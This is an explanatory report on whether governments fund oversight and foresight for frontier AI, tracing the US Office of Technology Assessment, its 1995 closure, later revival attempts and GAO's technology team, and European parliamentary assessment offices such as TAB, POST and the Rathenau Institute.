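# Whether governments invest in oversight and foresight for frontier AI, and why they seldom do

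## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, and the agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) that companies build on them. The few companies that make these systems generally know much more about them than any government does. To narrow this gap, a government can fund two kinds of work, oversight and foresight. Oversight means understanding what a technology and its makers are doing, with some power to act on that understanding. Foresight means studying where the technology might lead.

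Governments have tried oversight and foresight for new technologies for half a century. The US Congress set up an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members on the effects of new technologies, and European parliaments began to set up similar offices in the 1980s. Japan has run large surveys on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971. Since 2023, Britain, the United States, the European Union and others have set up bodies for frontier AI. Even so, people who study this history often conclude that governments do not take the work seriously, or not for long.

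### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that governments almost never invest in oversight and foresight. Richard Slaughter, a futurist based in Australia who has long argued for public foresight bodies, comes closest to it. In a book chapter, *Resistance and renewal*, he writes that such institutions "remain uncommon" and that very few nations have a high-quality national foresight capability. In *Questioning the Primacy of Technoscience*, he lists rigorous, forward-looking evaluation of technology among the things that "remain rare". These are an experienced observer's judgements and do not rest on a count. *Resistance and renewal* is also wrong about who closed the congressional office in 1995, which matters for explaining why such offices close. It blames the Reagan administration, but Reagan had left office six years earlier. Van Zwanenberg, Ely and Stirling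 record in *Emerging Technologies and Opportunities for International Science and Technology Foresight* that a Republican Congress cut off the money during Bill Clinton's first term.

The weaker version of the claim is that governments do invest, but late, in small amounts, and seldom for long. Slaughter (2024) takes a view closer to this version in *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*. He writes that foresight bodies spread in the late twentieth century and thrived for some years, until a turn towards small government made them look unnecessary. He also describes the resources devoted to assessing the effects of large language models as "minimal" compared with the sums spent building them. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, a survey of 135 countries. They find that AI governance is growing, but more slowly and thinly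 than the use of AI.

The strong version is much easier to refute, since a handful of countries with well-staffed, lasting bodies would be enough. The weaker version combines three claims that can fail separately, and the record already supports one and counts against another. Van Zwanenberg and his co-authors note that assessment offices outside the United States had less generous funding than the American one, which supports "little". They also note that assessment carried on in Europe after it declined in America, which counts against "seldom for long". "Little" also means nothing without a yardstick, because a critic can always say that a government should have spent more.

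### What counts as oversight and foresight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of the AI research process as the extent to which someone understands the process and exercises informed control over it. The definition works well for both companies and states. A ministry's oversight is incomplete if it reads companies' reports but can do nothing about them, or if it can ban a product it does not understand. One example of public oversight is the rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order that made companies share test results for their AI systems with the US government before release. The rule lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

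Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, done for lawmakers or the public. According to the United Nations' *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025), it typically looks three to five years ahead and ends with policy options. Germany's Office of Technology Assessment, which dates from 1990, has advised on teleworking, deepfakes and offshore wind farms.

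Strategic foresight has a longer reach and a looser grip. It is the organised study of several possible futures in order to improve decisions now. Its ancestor, the technological forecasting of the 1960s and 1970s, assumed that there was one future and tried to extrapolate to it; foresight gave up that assumption. Finland has a standing example in its Government Foresight Group, which, the OECD explains, helps to prepare a Government Report on the Future. (The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies.)

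Horizon scanning is the regular search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and foresight exercises often begin with it. An AI scanning team might watch for methods of training one model across many small, scattered computing sites, because such methods would weaken rules that rely on finding large data centres. The team would only report the signs, and others would work out the implications through foresight or assessment.

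Two activities look similar to oversight and foresight and can inflate the figures. One is promoting research. Van Zwanenberg and his co-authors give a standard definition of technology foresight as the attempt to identify research areas "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits", which is a way of choosing what to fund. In Britain's first national exercise, in the mid-1990s, panels from industry, government and universities looked for market trends and the science that would serve them. European Union foresight exercises inform the research agendas of Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. Such work may be valuable, but a budget line marked "foresight" can fund it without anyone being assigned to consider what might go wrong.

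Oversight and foresight also differ from ordinary regulation, which applies existing rules to particular firms and products. When the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million in 2019 for failing to explain clearly how it used people's data, it was enforcing an existing duty. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) contrasts managing the risks of a technology with what it calls anticipatory governance, which starts while researchers and companies are still developing the technology. The categories can overlap. A regulator that employs people to study where AI models are heading is doing both jobs, and it should be counted even though it also issues fines.

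### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, set out the main difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, firms and customers already depend on it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his description of this later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

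*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what the late stage could look like for frontier AI and how governments might lose the ability to impose an international halt on its development. Barnett belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are fairly easy to detect. Running the finished model takes only a few, and anyone who has the files can copy them. On this account, a government that waits until a dangerous model exists faces a much harder job than one that acts before training begins. A reader can accept that waiting makes the job harder without sharing Barnett's estimate of the danger.

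A calculation with invented numbers shows what early knowledge is worth. Suppose a new technology has a one in five chance of turning out badly. Redirecting it early costs 30, whether or not it would have turned out badly, and dealing with a bad outcome late costs 90. A government that knows nothing more should wait, since waiting costs 18 on average (a fifth of 90) and acting early costs 30. If the government had an assessment office that could always tell the good case from the bad, it would act early only in the bad case. Its average cost would fall to 6 (a fifth of 30), so the office is worth up to 12, the difference between 18 and 6.

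Real offices are less reliable than that. If this office catches only half of the bad cases, the average cost is 12 and the office is worth 6. If it also raises a false alarm in one of every four harmless cases, it is worth nothing. The dilemma that makes early public knowledge valuable also makes it easy to overpay for, so a government that declines to fund such an office is not always short-sighted.

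There are good reasons to expect assessment offices to be imperfect. Van Zwanenberg and his co-authors report that soon after the American office opened, it became clear that nobody could fully anticipate a technology's effects. This is partly because the effects depend on how people use the technology, and people change it as they use it. Assessors also have to decide which technologies to examine and which effects to count, and critics of the early assessments pointed out that these choices carried political assumptions but were presented as scientific. Frontier AI poses a further difficulty because much of the relevant evidence belongs to the companies.

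Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), argue that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. Roughly, a technology has an early and a late stage, its effects stay unknown until the late one, and by then whoever could have steered it has lost the means. They doubt that these assumptions still hold in general, and they point out that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma. His own remedies did not depend on better prediction. Genus and Stirling list several: keeping more than one technical option open, choosing designs that tolerate error, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and making reversible decisions. By that standard, a public body can justify its budget without forecasting anything correctly, if it helps a government stay able to change course.

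### Five measures

Chan and colleagues distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually achieved, because an organisation may have experts and tools but not use them, whether because of cost or neglect. No single figure for a public body is therefore enough to establish whether a government has invested seriously, but five measures together come closer.

Money is the obvious measure. A body's absolute budget shows what it can buy, and its budget relative to the industry shows whether it has any hope of keeping up. Adams and colleagues cite a figure of $581.7 billion for corporate investment in AI worldwide in 2025, up from about $200 billion in 2023. An office with $100 million a year therefore has one dollar for roughly every 5,800 that companies invest. Oversight bodies aren't expected to match industry spending, and the investment figure covers far more than frontier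 models, but the ratio is useful for comparing one body with another, or the same body over time. For example, if an office's budget stayed flat between 2023 and 2025, it fell by almost two thirds relative to corporate investment.

The next measure is how many people a body employs who could run a test on a model or spot the flaw in a company's own test, because money alone does not produce understanding. Access and legal powers also matter, including whether the staff can examine a model before its release, whether they can demand documents, and whether anyone must act when they find a problem. A body that depends on a company's goodwill may learn a great deal, but the company can end the arrangement.

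The independence of an oversight or foresight body depends partly on who chooses its topics and whether it can publish findings that embarrass its own government. Sitra, a Finnish futures organisation and fund, reports directly to parliament, not to a minister. A private memorandum may influence a minister as much as a published report, but outsiders cannot check it and it adds little to public knowledge.

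The last measure is whether an office survives a change of government. If one prime minister founds an office and the next keeps it, the interest in it was wider than one person's. It helps if a law establishes the office and its duties, because a minister or president cannot then end them alone. The law does not guarantee much, since a legislature can leave it in place but withhold the money, and an office can keep its name after losing its staff and purpose.

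### Which cases to count

Counting national AI strategies would be the easiest test of the claim but a very misleading one, as the survey by Adams and colleagues shows. The survey found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 governments (95 per cent), which on its own would suggest rejecting both versions of the claim. But only 28 countries, about a fifth, had independent oversight bodies, while 70 had put on training courses and workshops. Where a framework was in force, the survey found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases. The average score was about 35 out of 100.

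Counting countries also hides how few separate decisions produced a trend. Of the 76 gains in legally binding coverage that the survey recorded since its previous edition, 51 came from one law, the European Union's AI Act, which the researchers credited to each of 21 member states. The survey also covers labour rights, gender and governments' own use of AI, and its evidence stops in September 2025, so it doesn't show how well anyone oversees frontier models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) focuses more closely on that subject, assessing countries' readiness on six dimensions. It found the most progress in institutions and a lag in incident reporting and emergency response. Speeches are an even weaker guide, because they take almost no money or effort.

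Picking famous examples goes wrong in the opposite direction. To show what became of foresight, Slaughter names the Office of Technology Assessment, the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future and Australia's Commission for the Future, all of which have closed. Such a list can illustrate how offices close, but it cannot show that most of them do. The sample also has to include Japan's surveys and Germany's assessment office, along with well-funded regulators in other fields, such as nuclear safety, and the programme on ethical and social questions that accompanied the Human Genome Project. If governments have paid properly for oversight anywhere, those are likely places to find it, so leaving them out would prejudge the question.

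Offices that governments never founded are harder to study than offices that closed, because they leave no closing date or archive. According to the United Nations report, many developing countries have never carried out an assessment or foresight exercise and have minimal capacity to do so. Comparing only named institutions therefore makes governments as a whole look more interested in oversight and foresight than they are. A small advisory office that annoys nobody may also outlive a stronger one, so a long life is weak evidence of interest unless one knows what powers the office had and whether it used them.

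## The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and what followed it

In the 1960s and early 1970s the US Congress had to vote on antiballistic missiles, the Apollo space programme and a supersonic airliner, and many of the people who could explain these projects worked for the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied for advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Johnson administration then misled Congress about the Vietnam War, and members came to distrust the Nixon administration's figures too. In 1972 Charles Mosher, a Republican, told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act that year and Nixon signed it. The Congressional Research Service's history, *The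 Office of Technology Assessment*, quotes both speeches.

Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat, had been proposing such an office since 1967 to warn lawmakers early about the side effects of new technologies. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, concludes that the wish for advice independent of the executive branch mattered more. If so, Congress funded foresight partly because members already wanted to be better equipped for arguments with the president, and the office would also give them a better chance of winning those.

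Sceptics objected from the start. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco. An academic witness told a House hearing in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible" and that markets already guided technology well. Others feared an "Office of Technology Harassment" that would attack industry.

### How the office worked

Six senators and six representatives sat on the office's board, with each chamber's seats split equally between the parties. The chair alternated between the chambers every two years. Under the act, a committee chair or the board could request a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board, but ordinary members could do neither. Keiper (2005), in *Science and Congress*, adds that in practice the office also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and that the board had to approve each study before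 work began.

A small staff team did most of the research and writing for each report. A panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the issue usually advised them. For a 1993 study of drug development costs, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. Keiper estimates that perhaps 2,000 outsiders helped each year, compared with a staff of under 200. The finished report set out several policy options and the likely consequences of each, without recommending any. The board could also subpoena witnesses and documents, though it apparently never did.

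The office's early years went badly. Board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 a Republican quit the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy had made it a "one-man operation". Russell Peterson, who succeeded Daddario as director, ended the patronage but lasted less than a year and a half. John Gibbons, director from 1979 to 1993, built the office's reputation for being useful to both parties.

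Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment $2 million in fiscal 1974 and $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. In 2019 dollars, its funding rose almost fourfold, from $8.6 million to $33.4 million. Congress capped its staff at 130 from fiscal 1978 and at 143 from fiscal 1985, but the office also hired contractors. It produced about 750 products, including background papers, memoranda and workshop proceedings. Keiper counts a few hundred book-length assessments, at around half a million dollars per project. The office was large for a technology assessment body, though it cost only about one per cent of what Congress spent on itself.

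### From a request to a law

In 1983 a congressional committee asked the office to examine the polygraph, or lie detector. The staff reviewed existing laboratory and field studies, without running new experiments, to assess how well the evidence supported each use of the machine. They found that in criminal investigations the test detected deception better than chance, but with error rates that could be significant. They found no scientific validity in using it to screen personnel for security. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the test. Keiper credits the law "in no small part" to the office's report, which the Supreme Court has also cited.

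Keiper finds direct links to specific laws for only a handful of the office's reports, on subjects such as trucking and preventive health care. The office also sometimes persuaded Congress to drop a bill, and that influence is even harder to trace.

Supporters often point to the money the office saved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* credits a study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million. It also credits warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a government-backed body meant to develop substitutes for oil, with saving at least $60 billion.

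The basis for the Social Security figure can be traced. The agency planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years on new equipment, and the office reported in 1994 that the planners had thought too little about how the computers would improve service. Congress then used the report's options to save several hundred million dollars. Congress's auditors had already found problems with the plan, so the office deserves only part of the credit, but even a tenth of $368 million would have funded the office for more than a year and a half. The synthetic fuels figure is much weaker because it assumes that Congress would otherwise have kept spending, when falling oil prices were already undermining the case for synthetic fuel.

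Opponents of the office also cited a doubtful figure. Jack Kingston, a Georgia Republican, told the House in 2004 that closing the office had saved $274 million, according to the American Institute of Physics's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Nine years at the office's last budget would have cost about $200 million.

### Slowness, duplication and bias

Studies normally took 18 months to two years. Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, complained that reports came out after Congress had written the laws they might have influenced. The office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted in Leary (1995), *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, that this sometimes happened, but said that staff produced interim reports and testified at hearings when asked. Former staff also argued that they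 mostly worked on problems that developed slowly, which one phrase called "termites in the basement". Some reports did keep their value. For example, the office reissued its 1975 study of oil tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spill.

So the complaint is fair for a bill due next month, but much less so for a subject that comes back every few years. An office working on frontier AI would face both cases. After 18 months, a study of one company's model would describe a product the company had probably replaced, but a study of how to license or inspect AI developers might still be useful.

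Critics said as early as 1979 that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and in 1995 this was the main public argument for closing it. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House bill, said that the same work could be done by the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the research service was busy answering members' requests.

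Later events support Inouye. If others had been doing the same job, they would have continued, but GAO published no technology assessment until 2002, and in 1999 the research service spread most of its science analysts among other divisions. Congress did turn to the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory bodies. The number of reports it requested rose from about 22 per two-year Congress to 59 in 1997–98, but fell back to the old level by 2001–02. Academies studies took 18 months on average, not counting the six to nine months often needed to agree a contract, so they did not resolve the complaint about speed.

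The dispute over bias centred on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1983 plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. The office published three reports on it. Ashton Carter, a physicist under contract, wrote the 1984 paper on lasers and other beam weapons in space alone, without the usual advisory panel. He concluded that the prospect of a working defence was "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of national policy. A fuller and more balanced report in 1985 still offered supporters little hope. The 1988 report, about 900 pages in its classified version, found that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used it to argue for cutting back the programme.

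The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had praised the office's quality controls in 1984 but accused one of its divisions of putting efforts to discredit missile defence ahead of balanced analysis. Experts from the missile defence programme and Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, also questioned the 1984 paper's accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised against withdrawing it, though Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence.

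Two Democratic congressmen trained in physics have since defended the office by saying it was right. Rush Holt said in 2016 that the technology plainly would not work as claimed. At a 2019 hearing, Bill Foster pointed to a missile defence programme that the Pentagon had just cancelled for technical failures (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, *OTA Revival Hits A Wall*, 2019). But that programme used interceptors, so its failure is weak evidence about lasers in space.

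Even if the office was right, that would not settle the matter, because it had promised balance as well as accuracy. In 1984 it skipped the procedure that normally protected it, on the most partisan technical question of the decade, and published a sentence that came close to a policy recommendation. This was a serious lapse but weak evidence of a general slant, since reports on deregulation annoyed Democrats too. Richard Sclove, a later critic of the office's methods, raised a more basic objection, that the choice of questions in any such assessment is never neutral.

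### Neutrality as a way to survive

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, published a year after the office closed, the political scientist Bruce Bimber traces its history and argues that experts' political behaviour depends on the structure of the institution they serve. A president's adviser serves one person and does well by helping that person. Advisers to Congress answer to hundreds of people from two rival parties, either of which may soon be in charge. Taking sides is dangerous for them, so neutrality is the safer strategy.

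Gibbons followed this strategy, and for 14 years it worked. The office endorsed no bills and tried to keep out of controversy. By 1991 a joint project of two think tanks, one conservative and one centrist, found that members of both parties considered it highly credible. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) draws on Bimber to explain why this was not enough. The office had made few enemies, but no group of members needed it. As Gibbons told Leary, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Bimber noted that the office had a less formal role in lawmaking than its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, has to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, so members see its work constantly. The technology office mostly served committee chairs, but after the 1994 election the chairs were new, and the large class of new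 members hardly knew the office existed.

The Cato Unbound essay suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with one party's support. This seems doubtful for 1995, because the party most likely to support the office had just lost both chambers. The office might have protected itself better by serving more members of Congress, since members whose questions it had answered would have had some reason to object to its closure.

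### The votes of 1995

Republicans took control of Congress in January 1995 after promising to cut its spending on itself. The office was small, but closing it would show that they were serious. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that it was the first of several agencies they wanted to eliminate. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, they mainly wanted the moral authority to make deeper cuts elsewhere. Keiper adds that many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal, though they rarely admitted it in public.

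The bill that reached the House floor in June contained no money for the office. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, moved to restore some. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed to reduce the sum to $15 million and move the office into the Congressional Research Service, and the House agreed, 228 to 201. It then rejected the amended proposal, 213 to 214. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. The leaders agreed the next day to cancel the result, and the House then voted 220 to 204 to keep the $15 million.

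The Senate voted on 20 July. Its committee had proposed closing the office, and a bipartisan group offered an amendment to save the office's functions, again with $15 million. Orrin Hatch of Utah, who had quarrelled bitterly with Peterson over the office's plans in the 1970s, was one of the sponsors. The amendment failed by 54 to 45 and would have passed if five of its opponents had voted for it.

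A conference committee of negotiators from both chambers then had to reconcile the two bills. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) predicted that nearly all the Republican negotiators would oppose the office. They included Packard, who had promised to "fight to shut it down in conference" even though the House had voted to keep it. On 27 July the committee decided to close the office. After that, members of Congress could only accept or reject the funding for the whole legislative branch. President Clinton vetoed the bill, saying that Congress should not settle its own budget before everyone else's, but the same text later became law. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

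A majority of the House had voted to keep a smaller version of the office, and the Senate margin was narrow, which suggests that many members saw value in its work. Rivalry with the president explains only part of the office's history. The new Congress faced a president from the other party, as Congress had when it created the office in 1972, but it still gave up its own experts.

Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which still provides for the board, the director and subpoena power, so Congress could probably reopen the office by appropriating money and appointing a board. It did much the same for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on how federal agencies work. The conference also lost its funding in 1995, and Congress restarted it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

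### Attempts to bring it back

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to revive the office or fund a substitute. The table lists the main attempts, with the votes as recorded by the Congressional Research Service, AIP and Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018).

| Year | Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill to fund the office at $20 million a year, with 87 co-sponsors | No hearing and no vote |
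| 2004 | $30 million for technology assessment at GAO | House rejected it, 115 to 252 |
| 2007 | Senate bill to fund the office at $25 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2011, 2014 | $2.5 million to reopen the office | House rejected it both times |
| 2016 | $2.5 million to reopen the office | House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 | $2.5 million to reopen the office | House rejected it, 191 to 236 |
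| 2018 | $2.5 million to reopen the office | House rejected it, 195 to 217 |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House's own spending bill | House passed it; the final law left it out |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 representatives asking for $6 million | The office stayed closed |

Support in the House rose from 31 per cent of those voting in 2004 to 47 per cent in 2018, but the 2018 vote still split largely along party lines. The House approved money only in 2019, when Democrats controlled it. Cost does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the $2.5 million proposed was less than an eighth of the office's last budget. At the 2019 hearing Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, said that many Republicans had thought the office duplicated other sources and was no longer unbiased. Some Republicans have sponsored revival, including Senator Chuck Hagel in 2007 and Senator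 Thom Tillis in 2019, but never enough to bring it about.

The failures have also discouraged further attempts. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of its needs from the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how government runs. The panel recommended strengthening GAO and creating a science adviser for Congress. It did not evaluate reopening the old office, partly because Congress had declined to do so for more than two decades. Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether the panel should have considered political prospects at all. Leaving out an option because Congress had rejected it made the study much less useful as an assessment of what Congress needed.

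### The partial replacement at the Government Accountability Office

GAO's technology work began as a trial. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on one assessment, and in 2002 GAO reported on the use of fingerprints, face recognition and similar methods at the border. From then until the end of 2019 it published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year, with none in 2006–09 or 2012–14. Congress was partly responsible for the slow pace. For fiscal 2005 GAO asked for $545,000 and four new posts to do one assessment a year. The Senate's appropriations committee responded by requiring that future assessments have the support of the leaders of both chambers.

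In 2018 Congress changed course and asked GAO for a more prominent technology office. GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team in January 2019. That April it planned to increase the staff from 49 to 70 within the fiscal year and eventually to between 100 and 140, depending on demand. Output rose sharply. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026), by GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, lists 44 assessments published or under way since 2019, or about six a year. Assessments now include policy options, as the old office's did, and the team has begun issuing short papers on emerging trends.

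Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) predicted that Congress would let the team grow if legislators came to trust it. In June 2025, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the team's work, the House Appropriations Committee approved cutting GAO's fiscal 2026 budget by $396.5 million, or 49 per cent. *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* (Duffany, 2025), written for an advocacy group that wants the old office back, reports GAO's warning that it would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and might lose its technology assessments.

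The committee's Republican chairman said that the cut would curb GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Democrats saw it as punishment for GAO's finding that the White House was unlawfully withholding money that Congress had approved. The same bill would have required GAO to get Congress's permission before suing over withheld money. The House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2025) records that an attempt to remove this provision failed 28 to 34. The technology team had no part in this dispute. Being part of a large agency gave it more protection than the old office had, but also exposed it to disputes unrelated to technology.

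Congress did not enact the cut. GAO received $811.9 million for fiscal 2026, the same as the year before. Because pay and other costs keep rising, this was enough to fund the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff, down from the 3,556 it had in fiscal 2025. In May 2026 the House committee tried again, voting 34 to 28 for a fiscal 2027 bill that would cut GAO's budget by about a quarter, to $611.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026). The committee's Democrats say this would eliminate more than 1,000 jobs. The funding deadline is 11 December 2026, according to AIP.

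### What Congress knows about AI

GAO published its first general assessment of AI in March 2018. Eight of the 44 titles on Brown's list mention AI. Three of these concern generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They cover how developers build and train it, its commercial development, and its effects on people and the environment. The other five cover particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs and modelling natural hazards. Judging by the titles, none of the eight is mainly about testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities or keeping AI agents under control. The two trend papers published by April 2026 cover gene editing, manufacturing in space, biodegradable plastics, brain implants, general-purpose robots and orbital debris.

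Members of Congress can also ask GAO for direct help. GAO counted more than 640 such cases across all subjects in fiscal 2025, a third of them about the law on government spending. It counted over 1,100 the year before, but the two totals may not cover exactly the same services.

More reports might not help much if nobody has time to use them. The 2019 study for Congress found that the number of committee staff fell by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015. A Harvard report from the same year called Congress "one of the most advised bodies in the world" and argued that the problem was how little of the advice it could absorb. The Office of Technology Assessment had run into the same problem. It condensed its reports to a single page for busy members, and one representative's office asked whether the page could be double-spaced.

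This is a reason to put technical staff on the committees, but Congress would still need an assessment office. A committee aide with only a week to spare cannot do what the polygraph team did, and without such a team the aide will probably depend on information from companies and their lobbyists.

The latest proposal would strengthen GAO's existing technology assessment team. Congress has never written GAO's technology assessments into law and has directed them through the reports that accompany yearly spending bills. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body created by Congress, published a draft bill to change this, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*. The bill would oblige GAO to keep the team for ten years, give the team's staff "complete research independence" and require the team to carry out horizon scanning. It would also let GAO hire specialists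 in AI and several other fields outside the normal civil service rules.

Any member of Congress could ask the team for help, and at the start of each new Congress the team would have to tell every member which subjects it could cover. This would give it the wide circle of users that the old office lacked. However, the draft adds no power to obtain companies' records, which would be a serious gap if the team wanted to study frontier models. The dormant 1972 act is stronger in that respect because it includes the power of subpoena.

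The bill would authorise a modest $13.4 million a year, about two fifths of what the old office received in its last full year, measured in 2019 dollars. The fact sheet from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology says the bill would "appropriate" this sum, but the text only authorises it, so Congress would still have to vote the money every year. The history of the 1972 act shows how much that difference can matter. When the commission published the draft bill, it was still looking for members of either chamber to introduce it.

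## Technology assessment offices in European parliaments

By the time the American office closed in 1995, several European parliaments had their own, and most of these early offices still operate. They work together through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which dates from 1990. EPTA's *Full Members* lists 14 full members, including Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, France and Sweden. It also lists ten associates, among them Japan, Chile and the United States, which makes 24 in total, although the network's home page gives 23. EPTA's *Organisational rules* require a full member to serve a parliament and to have its own budget and secretariat, so all 14 have some money and staff, though often not much of either.

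### How the lasting offices are run

The Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, was slow to follow the American example. Its assessment office, called TAB after its German initials, opened in 1990. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* lists a motion to create such an office as early as April 1973, six months after Nixon signed the American act.

An institute in Karlsruhe has run TAB under contract from the start. The Bundestag's rules of procedure allow its research committee to commission assessments from an outside institution. In its data handbook, the Bundestag (2025) explains that this arrangement tied the office to expertise Germany already had, kept its administration flexible and reduced the risk of interference by political parties. The contract comes up for tender every five years, and the current one runs until 31 August 2028.

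A small group of committee members, one from each party group, usually meets every month with TAB's staff. It prepares every decision, from the choice of topics to the acceptance of finished reports, and works by consensus. This gives every party something close to a veto, which goes further than the American board's balance between two parties. It also makes it hard to accuse TAB of serving one side. The need for consensus could keep awkward subjects off the programme or encourage bland reports, but TAB has published some unwelcome conclusions. In a January 2025 study, while the federal government was promoting nuclear fusion, TAB concluded that there was no prospect of fusion contributing significantly to Germany's climate targets.

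TAB has a small budget. It was about €2.6 million a year in 2023, according to the science news service idw, and also had to cover partner institutes and outside experts. India Education Diary's *Karlsruhe Institute of Technology To Support The Bundestag For Another Five Years* puts its team at ten researchers. The American office received more than seven times as much money in its last full year, even before adjusting for almost three decades of inflation. In 2014 the Bundestag set aside €2.1 million a year for technology assessment, according to *Technikfolgenanalysen und Technikfolgenabschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag*, by its research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The increase since then roughly matches the rise in German consumer prices, so the office's real budget hardly changed in the decade when AI became a major political subject.

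Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) opened in 1989 with funding from donations, and the two Houses made it permanent in 2001. It is part of Parliament's administration and has a board of MPs, peers and outside experts. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a neutral briefing of about four pages that outside specialists check before publication. Doctoral students on short placements write many of them, which keeps the cost down. A busy member can read a POSTnote before a debate, so the format avoids the American office's slowness, but four pages leave no room for an analysis as thorough as the American polygraph study.

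The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands began in 1986 under another name. The education and science ministry pays for it and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences houses it, but it reaches its own conclusions. It advises parliament and organises public debate. Dutch assessors have been unusually ambitious about what an assessment can do. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues describe one approach that tried to influence engineers' decisions during design as well as votes in parliament, and a crop protection project that set out to change how policymakers defined the problem.

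The French office consists of 36 members of parliament, 18 deputies and 18 senators, with a scientific council of 24 experts and about 13 staff. Its budget was €300,000 a year from 2018 to 2020, not counting salaries, according to a paper by the Bundestag's research service. The French office is more likely than the American one to have defenders, because its 36 members would lose their seats on it if it closed.

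### Denmark and Flanders

Denmark's parliament founded its Board of Technology in 1986, and the board became known for consensus conferences, in which a panel of ordinary citizens questions experts and then writes its own conclusions. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues trace participatory assessment largely to Denmark and note that the discussion often mattered more than the resulting report. A 1995 law made the board permanent, but the national budget for 2012 ended its grant, and parliament repealed the law. The staff carried on as a private non-profit foundation that depends on project income.

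The Flemish Parliament, which serves the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, set up its own institute by decree in 2000 and closed it at the end of 2012. Like the American closure, the Danish and Flemish decisions were meant to save money. Offices this small make almost no difference to a public budget, so savings cannot fully explain why these particular bodies were cut, and the more likely explanation is that too few politicians minded losing them.

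With only two closures, any explanation of what the surviving offices did differently is partly a guess. Legal status does not explain their survival, because both closed bodies were backed by a law or decree, while TAB rests on a rule of procedure and a contract. The closed bodies' emphasis on public debate does not explain it either, because the Rathenau Institute shares that emphasis. TAB's five-year contract may have given it some protection, since it commits the Bundestag for longer than a yearly grant would, but POST and the Rathenau Institute have survived without one.

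Denmark is now only an associate member of the EPTA network, and Flanders is missing from its membership list. Danish expertise did not disappear, though, and staff from the network's offices met in Copenhagen in 2024 to compare kinds of report.

### The German study of ChatGPT

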